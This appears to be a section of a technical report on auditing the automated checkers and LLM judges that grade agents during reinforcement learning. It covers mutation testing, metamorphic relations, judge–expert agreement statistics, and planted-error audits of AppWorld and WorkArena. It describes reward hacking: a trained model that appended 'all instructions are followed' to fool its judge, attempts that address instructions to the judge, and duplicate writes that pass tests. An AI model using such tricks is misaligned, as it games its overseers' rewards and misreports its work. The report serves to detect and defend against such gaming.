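Budd and colleagues proved the coupling effect for a restricted kind of program called a *decision table*, which lists conditions and the actions that follow from each combination of them, such as the rules for granting a loan. If each rule has a distinct set of actions and some milder assumptions hold, tests that kill all the single-entry mutants also distinguish the table from every other table with the same conditions and actions. Each entry has at most two mutants, so a table with ten conditions and five rules has at most 100 mutants, compared with 1,024 possible inputs. The result can fail when two rules share the same actions. Budd and colleagues give an example of two different tables that agree on eight inputs, even though those inputs kill all the mutants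 of one of the tables.

The evidence for ordinary programs is experimental. Jia and Harman report that in Offutt's experiments on small programs, tests that killed all the single-change mutants also killed over 99% of those with two or three changes.

The dental note has an exception, however, in which two errors cancel out. The checker rejects the note with four chairs per clinic and the note with $1,500 per chair. With both errors, the total is 12,000 × 4 × $1,500, which is $72 million again, so the checker accepts the note. Random pairs of errors rarely cancel out, but professional errors aren't always random. An analyst whose balance sheet doesn't balance may insert whatever figure makes it balance. An auditor should therefore plant some pairs of errors that cancel out.

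*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) tested the method on real errors rather than combinations of planted ones, using 357 faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each fault, it compared sets of tests that were identical except that one included a test exposing the fault. If mutants are a fair substitute for real faults, the set with that test should also kill more mutants.

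Existing mutation operators were enough for 73% of the faults. Another 32 faults needed a stronger or new operator, such as one that swaps two arguments. Just and colleagues found no suitable operator for the remaining 63, about one in six of all the faults. In 37 of these, the programmer had used the wrong algorithm. The equivalent in professional work would be a memo that applies the wrong statute, or a valuation that uses the wrong method throughout. Such work may be fluent and internally consistent, and no small edit to a correct deliverable would produce it.

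Just and colleagues also found that test suites with higher mutation scores tended to detect more real faults, even after they controlled for how much of the program the tests ran. However, they didn't control for the number of tests, and a larger suite kills more mutants and finds more faults simply because it contains more tests.

*Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) examined 231 of the same Java faults and 68 faults in C programs. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when the test suites varied in size. Among suites of equal size, the correlations fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

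Mutants can still be useful. Papadakis and colleagues also compared the top 10% of test suites by mutation score with random suites of the same size. The top suites were better at detecting faults, by 11% on average for the Java programs and 46% for the C programs, but they showed no significant improvement for 40% of the Java faults. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved much like the real faults, so most of the mutation score reflected mutants that had little to do with those faults.

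Both studies are about code, so applying them to rubrics is only an analogy. A rubric with 30 criteria will usually reject more planted errors and more real bad work than one with five. If two rubrics differ in length, the difference in their mutation scores may mostly reflect that. A few mutants modelled on mistakes the policy has made are probably more useful than hundreds of random edits.

Andrews (2005) found that generated mutants resembled real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. If the same is true of memos and spreadsheets, a mutation score based on errors that an auditor invents by hand will make the checker look worse than it is.

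### A policy in training isn't a competent programmer

The most serious objection to testing a checker with small errors is that the policy's bad attempts may not be close to correct work. A competent programmer tries to write a correct program, so the mistakes leave it nearly correct. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever the checker accepts, whether or not it is close to correct work. A checker could reject every deliverable with a small error in it and still accept an attempt that gives three answers to a question with one, or that addresses an instruction to the judge.

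Rare failures matter more in training than in ordinary testing. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 takes an unusual form that the checker wrongly accepts. An audit with 100 edited reference solutions would probably miss that form. With 2,048 attempts in each round of training, it would appear about once every five rounds. If that attempt were the only one in its group to pass, the training update would strongly reinforce it.

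The two hypotheses matter only when the checker scores well. If it accepts a memo with the liability cap deleted, it has a flaw regardless of the policy being trained, and a policy can trigger that flaw just by leaving something out. The competent programmer hypothesis is needed only to infer from a high mutation score that a checker is safe, and that inference is weak for a policy in training. Mutation analysis can therefore justify rejecting or repairing a checker, but it can't certify that one is safe.

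A builder can strengthen the audit by including mutants with large errors, such as a blank page, a list of contradictory answers or the correct answer to a different task. Yang and colleagues derived their 201 mutation operators from 1,000 pairs of better and worse answers, so the operators reflect defects that occurred in real responses. However, operators derived this way can't cover shortcuts that no model has yet taken.

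Budd and colleagues tested their own method in "beat the system" experiments, in which an expert received a program, full knowledge of its errors and a mutation tool for Fortran. The expert then tried to find test data that killed every mutant but on which the program still gave the right output despite its errors. Across 11 programs with 25 errors, the expert managed to hide five. Killing every mutant exposed the other 20, whereas tests designed only to exercise every branch of the programs would have guaranteed the discovery of eight.

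When certain errors kept escaping detection, the researchers added new mutation operators. One early addition covered the mistake of forgetting that a Fortran loop always ran at least once. This is encouraging for audits that someone keeps updating. But one expert, working mostly alone, worked on 11 short programs, whereas a policy makes thousands of attempts in every round.

Some builders also search for shortcuts. In the system described in *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one AI agent writes a formal specification of eligibility rules and another writes a program to satisfy it. The system uses mutants to test whether the specification is sensitive to changes in the rules. A separate audit looks for programs that call the specification's own eligibility test instead of working out eligibility themselves. Such a program can pass formal verification, and making the specification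 more sensitive to small rule changes wouldn't necessarily expose it.

### Relations between results

Mutation analysis starts from work known to be correct. Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed, needs only a metamorphic relation, like the earlier rule for exponentials. The tester takes a *source input*, transforms it into a *follow-up input*, runs the program on both and compares the outputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a rule, for a program *f*, as an implication:

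$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n))$$

In metamorphic testing, whenever the inputs satisfy the relation *R*ᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the relation *R*ₒ. In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. It answered that the question was open, but after a paraphrase it answered that the sentence did follow, so at least one answer was wrong. One relation can test any number of inputs, which Terragni considers the method's main economic advantage over labelling answers by hand.

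Finance has many such relations. A company's earnings per share are its profit for ordinary shareholders divided by the weighted average number of shares during the year. If the profit is $12 million and the average is 4 million shares, earnings per share are $3.00. If the average doubles to 8 million and the profit stays the same, earnings per share must halve to $1.50.

A checker can apply this relation to a submitted spreadsheet by doubling the share count and recalculating. If the result is still $3.00, the model typed the figure in instead of calculating it.

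An auditor can also use the relation to test the checker. The source input is the original set of files with a deliverable that says $3.00. For the follow-up, the auditor doubles the share count in the files, changes the deliverable to $1.50 and halves the expected figure if the rubric stores one. The verdict should stay the same. If the auditor makes the other changes but leaves $3.00 in the deliverable, the checker should reject it.

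The relation must specify exactly what doubles. If a company with 4 million shares issues another 4 million halfway through the year, the weighted average is 6 million, and earnings per share fall to $2.00. An auditor who overlooked the weighting would report a fault in a correct checker.

Two kinds of relation are useful for checkers. An *invariance* relation requires the result to stay the same after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a new client name. A *directional* relation requires the result to change in a particular direction. For example, removing the liability cap from a contract that needs one should lower the score. Cho and colleagues' catalogue of 191 relations for language tasks includes many of both kinds. Swapping in synonyms should leave the answer unchanged, and adding positive text should make a verdict on the writer's mood more positive.

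A directional relation can require either that an added error must not raise the score or that it must lower the score. A checker that gives every deliverable full marks satisfies the first version but violates the second. However, the second version can wrongly fail a sound checker if the source deliverable already scores zero, because the score cannot fall further.

Planting an error in a correct deliverable is in effect a directional test, and a harmless edit is an invariance test. Metamorphic relations also apply to work whose quality nobody has established, including the policy's own attempts. Suppose the checker accepts an oddly written memo. The auditor deletes every sentence that answers the client's question and submits the memo again. If the checker still accepts it, the shortened memo is a definite false positive, even if nobody has decided whether the original was good. This partly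 answers the objection about optimisation, because the test can start from the strange work that a policy produces.

### How a checker can satisfy every relation and still be wrong

Suppose the earnings-per-share task's author mistakenly used the company's operating profit of $20 million instead of the $12 million left for shareholders. The checker then expects $5.00 per share. If the auditor changes the client's name, the checker's verdicts stay the same. If the auditor doubles the share count in the files and the checker recalculates, it expects half as much, $2.50. If the auditor doubles both profit figures, it expects twice as much, $10.00. If the auditor changes the figure in an accepted answer, the checker rejects it. The checker passes all these tests even though it accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one.

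The relations compare the checker's results only with one another. Any checker whose expected answer is a fixed multiple of the right one, here five-thirds, would satisfy the relations about doubling. More relations narrow the possibilities, but identifying the right standard among those that remain requires outside information. Cho and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the methods complement each other. Labelled answers revealed more faults than relations did, but relations caught 11% of the failures that the labelled answers missed.

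In this example, a single correct deliverable with the figure $3.00 would reveal the error, because the checker would reject it. But when one expert writes both the rubric and the reference solution, both may contain the same wrong figure, $5.00. The checker will then accept the solution, and the test will miss the error. An auditor should therefore have someone else solve at least some of the tasks from the original files, without seeing the rubric.

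## Comparisons of checkers with expert judgments

Another way to find a checker's error rate is to have practitioners mark the same work and compare their verdicts with the checker's. Published results vary widely. A judge agreed with experts on about 79% of criteria in one set of legal tasks and on 98.5% in APEX-Agents. Much of the difference seems to come from what the criteria require rather than how good the judge is.

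### The APEX-Agents judge

Vidgen and colleagues tested the January judge on 60 tasks, 20 from each profession, using final outputs from three models for every task. The tasks have 249 criteria in total, which makes 747 verdicts across the three models. Experts labelled each one without seeing the judge's verdict.

| Expert's label | Judge says met | Judge says not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
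| Met | 208 | 4 | 212 |
| Failed | 7 | 528 | 535 |

The judge accepted 7 of the 535 failed criteria, a false positive rate of 1.3%, and rejected 4 of the 212 met criteria, a false negative rate of 1.9%. Only one of the seven false positives was on work by Gemini 3 Flash, the model that also served as the judge. This gives no sign that the judge favoured its own work, but with only 84 criteria for that model, a modest bias could easily go unnoticed.

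The error rate is imprecise because it is based on only seven errors in 535, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 2.7%. The real uncertainty is larger because three outputs share each criterion, and if the judge misreads a criterion, it may make the same mistake on all three.

An average of 1.3% could also mean either that the judge makes occasional mistakes on any criterion, or that it accepts nearly anything on a few criteria and makes no mistakes on the rest. The second case is worse for training, because the policy would get full reward for almost any answer on the few tasks with those criteria.

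### BankerVerifierBench

Dücker and colleagues at Handshake AI built a harder test called BankerVerifierBench. They drew 24 tasks at random from a set of 100 that imitate the work of junior investment bankers, such as building a merger model. These tasks take a banker five hours on average, and each rubric has 67 to 128 criteria, 2,464 in all. One of two models made a single attempt at each task. Two practising bankers opened the files and independently marked every criterion, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements and corrected mistakes.

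The two bankers gave the same verdict on 92.1% of the criteria. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since both marked most criteria as met. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each rater gave as many "met" verdicts as it actually did, but at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The final labels count 66.3% of the criteria as met, so the agreement expected by chance is about 0.663² + 0.337², or 0.553. Kappa is then (0.921 − 0.553)/(1 − 0.553), or 0.82. The APEX-Agents matrix gives a kappa of 0.96 between the judge and the experts.

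Plain accuracy is a poor measure here, because a checker that marked everything as met would be right 66.3% of the time. Dücker and colleagues therefore report *F1* on the unmet criteria. It combines precision, the share of the checker's "unmet" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of truly unmet criteria that the checker finds:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

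A checker that accepts everything finds no unmet criteria and scores zero.

The paper compares Gandalf, its own checker, with Archipelago, AutoRubric and Agent-as-a-Judge, an agent that follows a fixed sequence of steps to find and read files. The table gives each checker's percentage of wrong verdicts for each of the nine kinds of check, which the paper calls capabilities. All four checkers used Gemini 3 Flash. The last row gives the cost of grading all 24 attempts once.

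| What the checker must do | Criteria | Gandalf | Archipelago | Agent-as-a-Judge | AutoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a figure from its inputs | 522 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 19.3 | 11.8 |
| Inspect fonts, colours and layout | 406 | 16.1 | 16.2 | 25.0 | 17.0 |
| Compare a stated figure with the brief or source | 399 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| Confirm that required sections and files exist | 322 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 13.6 | 7.0 |
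| Trace a value between sheets or files | 227 | 15.4 | 14.5 | 28.8 | 14.1 |
| Check labels and titles | 223 | 9.0 | 10.3 | 16.0 | 9.7 |
| Check disclosures and claims in the text | 129 | 10.3 | 8.0 | 14.5 | 9.3 |
| Check dates and the order of periods | 123 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| Check accounting signs and identities | 113 | 10.9 | 13.0 | 23.9 | 16.2 |
| **All criteria** | **2,464** | **9.2** | **10.3** | **18.5** | **11.1** |
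| **Cost** | | **$9.81** | **$46.73** | **$53.25** | **$80.92** |

Gandalf had an F1 of 0.864, compared with 0.852 for Archipelago and 0.702 for Agent-as-a-Judge. AutoRubric also had a lower F1 than Gandalf. The gap between Gandalf and Archipelago is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Every checker was wrong on at least 14% of the criteria that involve tracing a value between files. This weakness is worrying because a policy can type the same number into two sheets instead of linking them.

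Cost matters more in training than in a benchmark. Generating the 24 attempts cost $14.36, and grading them with AutoRubric cost more than five times as much. AutoRubric resends the full log of the attempt for every criterion. With the more expensive GPT-5.4, a single task cost $189, so the researchers stopped the run. Gandalf grades about half a rubric in each session and can reuse what it has already read. Smaller batches of 16 criteria raised its F1 slightly, from 0.862 to 0.880, but cost two and a half times as much.

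Handshake AI sells expert-written training data, as do Mercor and Scale AI, whose study of legal and financial answers comes later. All three have a commercial interest in showing that automated checkers work, and Handshake AI tested its own product against its rivals. But it released the labels and code, so a buyer can repeat the banking comparison. It also tested RewardKit, another group's checker that lets an agent open the files. With the same models, RewardKit's F1 was within about 0.01 of Gandalf's, and it cost 24 to 44% less. Gandalf's advantage therefore seems to come from letting the judge examine the files, rather than from anything specific to Gandalf.

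### Why the banking results look worse

The January APEX-Agents judge would have an F1 score of about 0.99. Archipelago, the APEX-Agents grading system, gave wrong verdicts 1.5% of the time on Mercor's tasks and 10.3% of the time on Handshake AI's, though it used Gemini 3 Flash in both tests.

Most APEX-Agents tasks require a short message, and the judge only has to find a particular figure or conclusion in it. In BankerVerifierBench, the judge works through spreadsheets and slide decks, and many of the criteria concern formatting or links. That isn't the whole explanation, because Archipelago was wrong on 5.3% of the criteria that only compare a stated figure with its source. A figure is probably harder to find in a workbook with many tabs than in a two-line message. The bankers also disagreed with each other on 8% of the criteria before the senior reviewer stepped in, so some of these criteria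 are hard for anyone to judge.

The ranking changes again outside banking. Dücker and colleagues ran the same checkers on an internal set of personal-assistant tasks, such as sending messages and making bookings. Gandalf was wrong on 5.3% of criteria, AutoRubric on 7.6% and Archipelago on 21.8%. Archipelago rejected about half of the criteria the agent had met, probably because comparing files doesn't show whether a message was sent. A buyer shouldn't assume that a checker's published accuracy will hold in a different environment.

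### Two checkers with the same F1

F1 gives equal weight to false positives and false negatives, but they have different effects in training. Dücker and colleagues report both (they call a wrong rejection a false positive, whereas here it is a false negative). When they changed the model inside Gandalf, F1 hardly changed, but the balance between the two kinds of error changed a great deal.

| Model inside Gandalf | F1 | Unmet criteria accepted | Met criteria rejected |
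|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | 115 of 831 (14%) | 111 of 1,633 (7%) |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.849 | 22 of 831 (3%) | 266 of 1,633 (16%) |

The difference in F1 could be chance, so F1 gives no reason to prefer either model, but the first accepts five times as many unmet criteria as the second. For tasks that the policy rarely solves, the second looks much better, even though it would slow learning by rejecting some good work.

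### Law, consulting and other finance

There is less evidence for law and consulting, and much of it comes from written answers rather than files. In *PRBench*, a Scale AI study, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had two experts and several LLM judges mark two models' answers to 101 legal and financial questions. The study pools the two fields. *LexRubric* (2026) covers only legal tasks and compares one judge, the open model Qwen3.6-27B, with three legal experts.

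For consulting, *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses long reports that models wrote in answer to questions from people with MBAs or equivalent experience. Its measure, *macro-F1*, averages the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compares a panel of three models with three financial analysts on research reports.

The most recent comparison, from Google DeepMind, does involve files. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent judge on 50 tasks from nine sectors in a benchmark that includes law, finance and business. Three experts marked each deliverable.

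| Study | Field | Checker and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Law and finance | kappa 0.60 | kappa 0.59 |
| *LexRubric* | Law | 79.4%, kappa 0.59 | |
| Wang and colleagues | Consulting | macro-F1 0.83 | kappa 0.91 (all fields) |
| Wang and colleagues | Finance | macro-F1 0.72 | kappa 0.91 (all fields) |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Finance | 84.8%, kappa 0.69 | 81.1%, kappa 0.62 |
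| Singh and colleagues | Nine sectors | 96.2%, kappa 0.91 | 99.8% |

Wang and colleagues' figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge they tested in 2025. Newer models may do better.

In two of these studies the judge agrees with the experts at least as well as the experts agree with each other, but this doesn't show that the judge is as good as an expert. Suppose two experts each make random, independent mistakes on 10% of criteria. They agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Suppose a judge is also wrong on 10% of criteria, but always on those where the answer uses a certain vague phrase. If the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the phrase, the judge also agrees with each of them 82% of the time. Unlike the experts' random mistakes, the judge's mistakes can be exploited by a policy that learns to use the phrase.

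When experts agree almost perfectly with each other, a judge's disagreement with them is easier to interpret, because it must come mostly from the judge. Singh and colleagues' judge disagreed with the experts on 3.8% of verdicts, while the experts disagreed with each other on only 0.2%. The test conditions were favourable, since each criterion states the expected value or property and the study left out criteria with the two lowest weights, which make up almost half of the benchmark.

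Rubrics of this kind help. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial-modelling tasks, the correlation between a judge's scores and an expert's rose from 0.204 to 0.627 when the judge received the rubric. Human graders using the rubric reached 0.965. Their remaining disagreements were mostly about whether someone else could verify and maintain the financial model, and rarely about numbers.

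Without a rubric, even experts often disagree about which of two deliverables is better. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of work from many occupations, experts compared unlabelled deliverables, spending over an hour on each comparison. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. *ICBCBench* (2026) reports that automated judges comparing financial reports agreed with experts 72.9% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other, and describes the judges' scoring as having "super-human" stability. The small lead over the experts is weak evidence for that, because there were only 36 evaluation samples.

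The consulting judge in *EnterpriseBench* (2026), a different benchmark from Surge AI's Corecraft, gives scores out of ten instead of pass-or-fail verdicts. Three people scored 500 transcripts of consulting cases with the same rubric. The judge's scores followed theirs closely overall, but less so for quantitative reasoning and communication. To calculate a false positive rate from such results, a builder would have to choose a passing score.

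Kappa has a similar limitation, because it combines wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. In Wang and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, both without extended reasoning, had nearly the same macro-F1 (0.763 and 0.752), although they differed from the experts in opposite directions. GPT-4.1 marked about 5 percentage points more criteria as met than the experts did, while Claude Sonnet 4 marked 5 to 10 points fewer, depending on which model wrote the report.

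Because expert labels are expensive, some builders measure agreement among several judges instead. *FinResearchBench II* keeps only the criteria on which three models agree unanimously, and on its test set unanimous verdicts usually matched the analysts'. This may be a reasonable way to discard vague criteria, but higher agreement doesn't reliably show that a rubric has improved. When *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a way of clarifying rubrics without human labels, the judges agreed more with each other but no more with people.

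### How a low error rate can still spoil the reward

The judge had a false positive rate of 1.3% on the APEX-Agents test set. This did little harm there because experts had marked 28% of the criteria as met, and only 7 of the 215 criteria that the judge accepted were wrong. At the same false positive rate, a larger share of the accepted criteria would be wrong if correct work were rare.

Take a task with a single criterion, and let *p* be the share of attempts that are correct, *f* the false positive rate and *t* the share of correct attempts that the judge accepts. The undeserved share of the rewarded attempts is

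$$\frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + pt}$$

With the January judge's rates, *f* = 1.3% and *t* = 98.1%, 10,000 attempts turn out as follows.

| Correct attempts | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Undeserved share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,905 | 65 | 1% |
| 10% | 981 | 117 | 11% |
| 2% | 196 | 127 | 39% |
| 0.5% | 49 | 129 | 73% |

At a success rate of 2%, about the lowest that some of Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept for training, 39% of rewards are undeserved. Given the confidence interval for the false positive rate, this share could be anywhere from about 21% to 57%.

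By the same calculation, if a single-criterion task had a 2% success rate and the error rates measured with Gemini 3 Flash as the model inside Gandalf, 88% of rewards would be undeserved. With GPT-6.1-Sol's error rates, 61% would be. Neither would be acceptable, but GPT-6.1-Sol, the stricter judge, is clearly better.

When a task has several criteria, requiring an attempt to meet all of them makes the judge less likely to pass bad work. The judge accepts an unmet criterion 1.3% of the time, so if its mistakes are independent, an attempt that fails two criteria passes about once in 6,000 attempts. An attempt that fails only one criterion can pass through a single mistake. Requiring every criterion also rejects more good work, since a judge that accepts each met criterion 98.1% of the time passes a perfect answer with four criteria only 93% of the time.

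### When a checker makes no mistakes

When an audit of *n* independent cases finds no false positives, the earlier formula (1 − *q*)^*n* leads to a simple upper limit on the true rate *q*. Setting it to 5% and taking logarithms gives

$$n\ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so *q* is about 3/*n*. With no errors in 300 cases, an auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

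To keep undeserved rewards under 10% on the 2% task, with *t* still at 98.1%, the false positive rate must be below about 0.22%. To show this, the checker must reject all of around 1,350 wrong attempts. If an expert needs five minutes to confirm that each attempt is wrong, the work takes more than 110 hours. The cases must also be independent, and 100 criteria from a single spreadsheet are not 100 independent cases. For this reason, Dücker and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, of which they had only 24.

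Builders can rarely afford to compare a checker with expert judgments on every task. They can pool similar criteria from many tasks, but this only bounds the average error rate, and one criterion could still accept every response.

### Why agreement doesn't carry over to training

A bound from the 3/*n* rule also applies only to cases like those tested. The January APEX-Agents judge made no mistakes on the 480 gold outputs, which were graded on about 1,950 criteria in total. If those criteria were independent, the rule would put the judge's false negative rate below about 0.15%. But on work by models, the same judge rejected 1.9% of the criteria that experts had marked as met. This is probably because experts wrote each gold output and its rubric to match, while a model may express a correct answer in a way the rubric's author didn't expect.

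Expert labels also can't reveal a fault in the criterion itself if the experts apply it literally. For example, an expert and a judge can both correctly mark the right figure as present in one of the hedged answers that Mercor found in July. They agree, but the answer still gets the reward. To catch this, the expert would have to say, before seeing the rubric, whether the whole deliverable is acceptable.

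The main difficulty is that training changes which attempts occur. Suppose wrong attempts come in several kinds, where kind *k* makes up a share *s*ₖ of them and the checker accepts a fraction *f*ₖ of that kind. The overall false positive rate is

$$f = \sum_k s_k f_k$$

An agreement study measures *f* for the mix of attempts its chosen models produce. Training increases the share of the kinds of attempts the checker accepts most often, so *f* can rise even though the checker hasn't changed.

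For example, suppose a judge accepts 1% of ordinary wrong answers but accepts every answer that ends by declaring that it meets all the requirements. If one wrong answer in 1,000 has such an ending, the judge accepts 1.1% of wrong answers overall, and a study with 535 failed criteria would be too small to distinguish that from 1%. If training makes the ending appear in half of the wrong answers, the rate rises to 50.5%.

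Researchers at Meta saw this kind of behaviour when they trained a model to follow complex instructions, which isn't a professional task in the sense used here. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that early in the experiments the model began adding statements such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. A judge fine-tuned on human labels, which agreed more closely with experts (F1 of 0.728, against 0.515 for the original), was harder to exploit. But the researchers also had to add a criterion against such self-praise, and they did so only after the model had started to produce it.

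To learn *f*ₖ for unusual kinds of bad work before training, a builder needs someone to produce that work deliberately and submit it to the checker, because a sample of ordinary attempts may not include any.

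## Experiments that plant errors in correct work

Several research groups have added errors to correct work and submitted the results to a checker. Their experiments use simulated apps, office software, code and general questions, but none uses a legal memo, a consulting report or a valuation model. Abrich's audit of two benchmarks comes closest to professional work. One of the benchmarks, WorkArena, runs on ServiceNow, which companies use to handle IT requests and track equipment.

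### Edited runs in AppWorld and WorkArena

The other benchmark, AppWorld, simulates everyday apps such as a payment service and a music player. In one task, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a work dinner. The benchmark's reference solution sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker received the same request twice, but the run still passed AppWorld's tests.

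The audit covered 48 AppWorld tasks and 39 WorkArena tasks, with three variants of each task template. Abrich wrote the edits by hand after reading the checkers' source code. Some edits left work missing or wrong. For example, the edited run reported success without doing anything, skipped its last change, or entered a different amount. Other edits kept everything the task asked for and added something extra. In AppWorld, the run repeated its last *write*, meaning the last call that changes stored data. In WorkArena, it filled in a form field that the task didn't mention.

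An accepted run counted as a false positive only if Abrich's separate check of the saved state confirmed the damage.

| Planted error | Benchmark | Runs | Rejected | Accepted, but harmless or unconfirmed | Confirmed false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | AppWorld | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing or wrong work | WorkArena | 93 | 84 | 9 | 0 |
| Unrequested change | AppWorld | 48 | 9 | 33 | 6 |
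| Unrequested change | WorkArena | 36 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

The nine accepted WorkArena omissions were harmless because the form already contained the requested value by default, so skipping the field left a correct record. In the 33 unconfirmed AppWorld runs, repeating the write added nothing that the separate check could count. For example, liking a song a second time adds no new record. The repeat changed the data in only 15 runs, and the tests accepted six of those.

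Both checkers were good at testing the requested values. Abrich also gave each checker correct runs of slightly different tasks, such as one with another amount or recipient. The checkers rejected all 118 runs in which the task differed from the requested one in a single detail.

### Why the extra changes passed

The tests for the dinner task store each new payment request under the coworker who receives it, then compare the entries with the expected shares. Two identical requests to one coworker share an entry, so the tests miss the duplicate. The tests for a music queue task also miss duplicates, because they compare sets of songs and a set contains each song only once. All six false positives come from these two templates.

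Accounting checkers could easily have this flaw. Suppose a checker looks up each expected invoice number in a ledger and compares the amounts. If the agent posts one invoice twice, every lookup still succeeds, but the company's costs are overstated.

WorkArena guards against extra changes with a script in the web page that sets a flag when a field outside the task changes. The checker reads this flag, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases it. When the checker ran only once, after submission, it accepted all 36 edited runs.

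The software that runs WorkArena normally calls the checker after every step an agent takes, and an agent may fill in a field and submit the form in separate steps. Abrich therefore repeated the experiment with a check after each field.

| Extra field | When the run filled it | Runs | Runs with full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | First | 12 | 0 |
| Drop-down list | Last | 4 | 0 |
| Text, or a link to another record | Last | 8 | 8 |

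The likely explanation is timing. A browser reports a change to a drop-down list immediately, but a change to a text field only when the user moves on. If the next click is on the submit button, the flag appears just as the browser leaves the page and may be lost, though it survived submission in two runs. So the same unwanted entry can earn no reward or full reward, depending on the order in which the agent fills in the form.

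### The repairs and the effect on rewards

Adding one assertion per template fixed the gap in the AppWorld tests. For the dinner task, the number of new requests had to equal the number of coworkers who still owed money. For the music task, the queue had to grow by exactly the requested number of songs. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted the six matching correct runs.

They also passed all 13 older agent runs that the original tests had passed. In one of these runs, the agent had started playing music without being asked, which neither version of the tests detected. Counting the new records therefore closes one gap but doesn't check everything that should stay the same.

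For WorkArena, Abrich stored the flag outside the page. This version of the checker rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

Three published reinforcement learning methods train on tasks that include the dinner template and compute their rewards from AppWorld's test results alone. A run with a duplicate request would therefore earn the same reward as a correct run, and training would neither encourage nor discourage the duplicate. Abrich trained no model, so it is unknown whether a policy would learn to make duplicate requests.

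Agents sometimes repeat this call. Among 249 published AppWorld runs that created a payment request, 29 repeated it with identical details, and six left two identical requests in the database. All 29 failed the tests. In nine, one of the failed tests required exactly one new request, a kind of check the dinner task lacked.

### What the method requires

The audit has six requirements:

1. The auditor can reset the environment to the same starting state.
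2. A reference solution exists, and the checker accepts it.
3. A program can edit and replay the agent's actions.
4. The checker is deterministic, and the auditor can run it both unmodified and in a repaired copy.
5. Evidence independent of the checker can confirm the specific damage.
6. The checker's expectations stay fixed throughout the audit.

WorkArena failed on some of these points. Its hardware asset form gave each run a new serial number, so edited and correct runs had different starting values. This ruled out 27 of the 84 planned pairs. In another 21, the edited run encountered a hidden or locked field.

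The sixth requirement comes from a mistake in an earlier version of the audit, which reported nine more false positives on the hardware form. Abrich later found that the audit's code had overwritten the serial number the checker expected. With the original serial number in place, the checker would have rejected those records. An auditor who finds a false positive should therefore confirm that the audit software didn't cause it.

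An environment for memos or spreadsheets can easily meet the first three requirements, because the files are simple to restore and the auditor can edit the deliverable directly. An LLM judge doesn't meet the fourth, so the auditor has to run the judge several times on each mutant and report how often it accepts that mutant. The fifth is harder to meet because no database query can establish that a memo gives bad advice.

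### Why the counts are not error rates

Abrich looked for weaknesses in the source code and designed edits to exploit them. WorkArena accepted 100% of these extra changes and AppWorld accepted 12.5% (6 of 48), but these rates don't apply to extra changes in general, because different edits would give different percentages. The only extra change Abrich tried in AppWorld was a repeat of the last write, so deleted files and unwanted messages remain untested there.

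The runs also aren't independent. Of the 109 combinations of template and edit that were run more than once, 107 got the same verdict every time. The six AppWorld false positives amount to two findings, and the 36 in WorkArena come from 12 fields on two forms.

Abrich's company develops tools that check whether automated actions had their intended effect, so it stands to gain from findings like these. But the code and evidence are public, and a buyer can recompute the counts without access to either benchmark.

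An August 2026 study by Sun reached a similar result with a different method. According to Abrich's summary, Sun edited snapshots of the final state in three benchmarks (τ²-bench, ToolSandbox and AppWorld) and ran the official checkers on them. The checkers rejected 100 of 110 harmful edits. The ten they missed were all in ToolSandbox and changed data outside the task. Sun's AppWorld sample contained no applicable edits of that type, so the study doesn't conflict with the duplicates Abrich found there.

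Editing a snapshot is simpler than replaying a run, but it can create states that no agent could reach through the application. It also bypasses any safeguard that operates during the run. In WorkArena, for example, editing snapshots could not have shown that the page script catches an extra entry in a drop-down list but misses one in a text field.

### Faults in the tools themselves

A check of the saved state assumes that the application works properly. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested that assumption for 34 tools that agents use to change records in four benchmarks. For most tools, they rewrote the published description as a *contract*, a list of conditions that a program can test, and checked the tool's behaviour against it. They confirmed seven defects in tools and one in a grading method.

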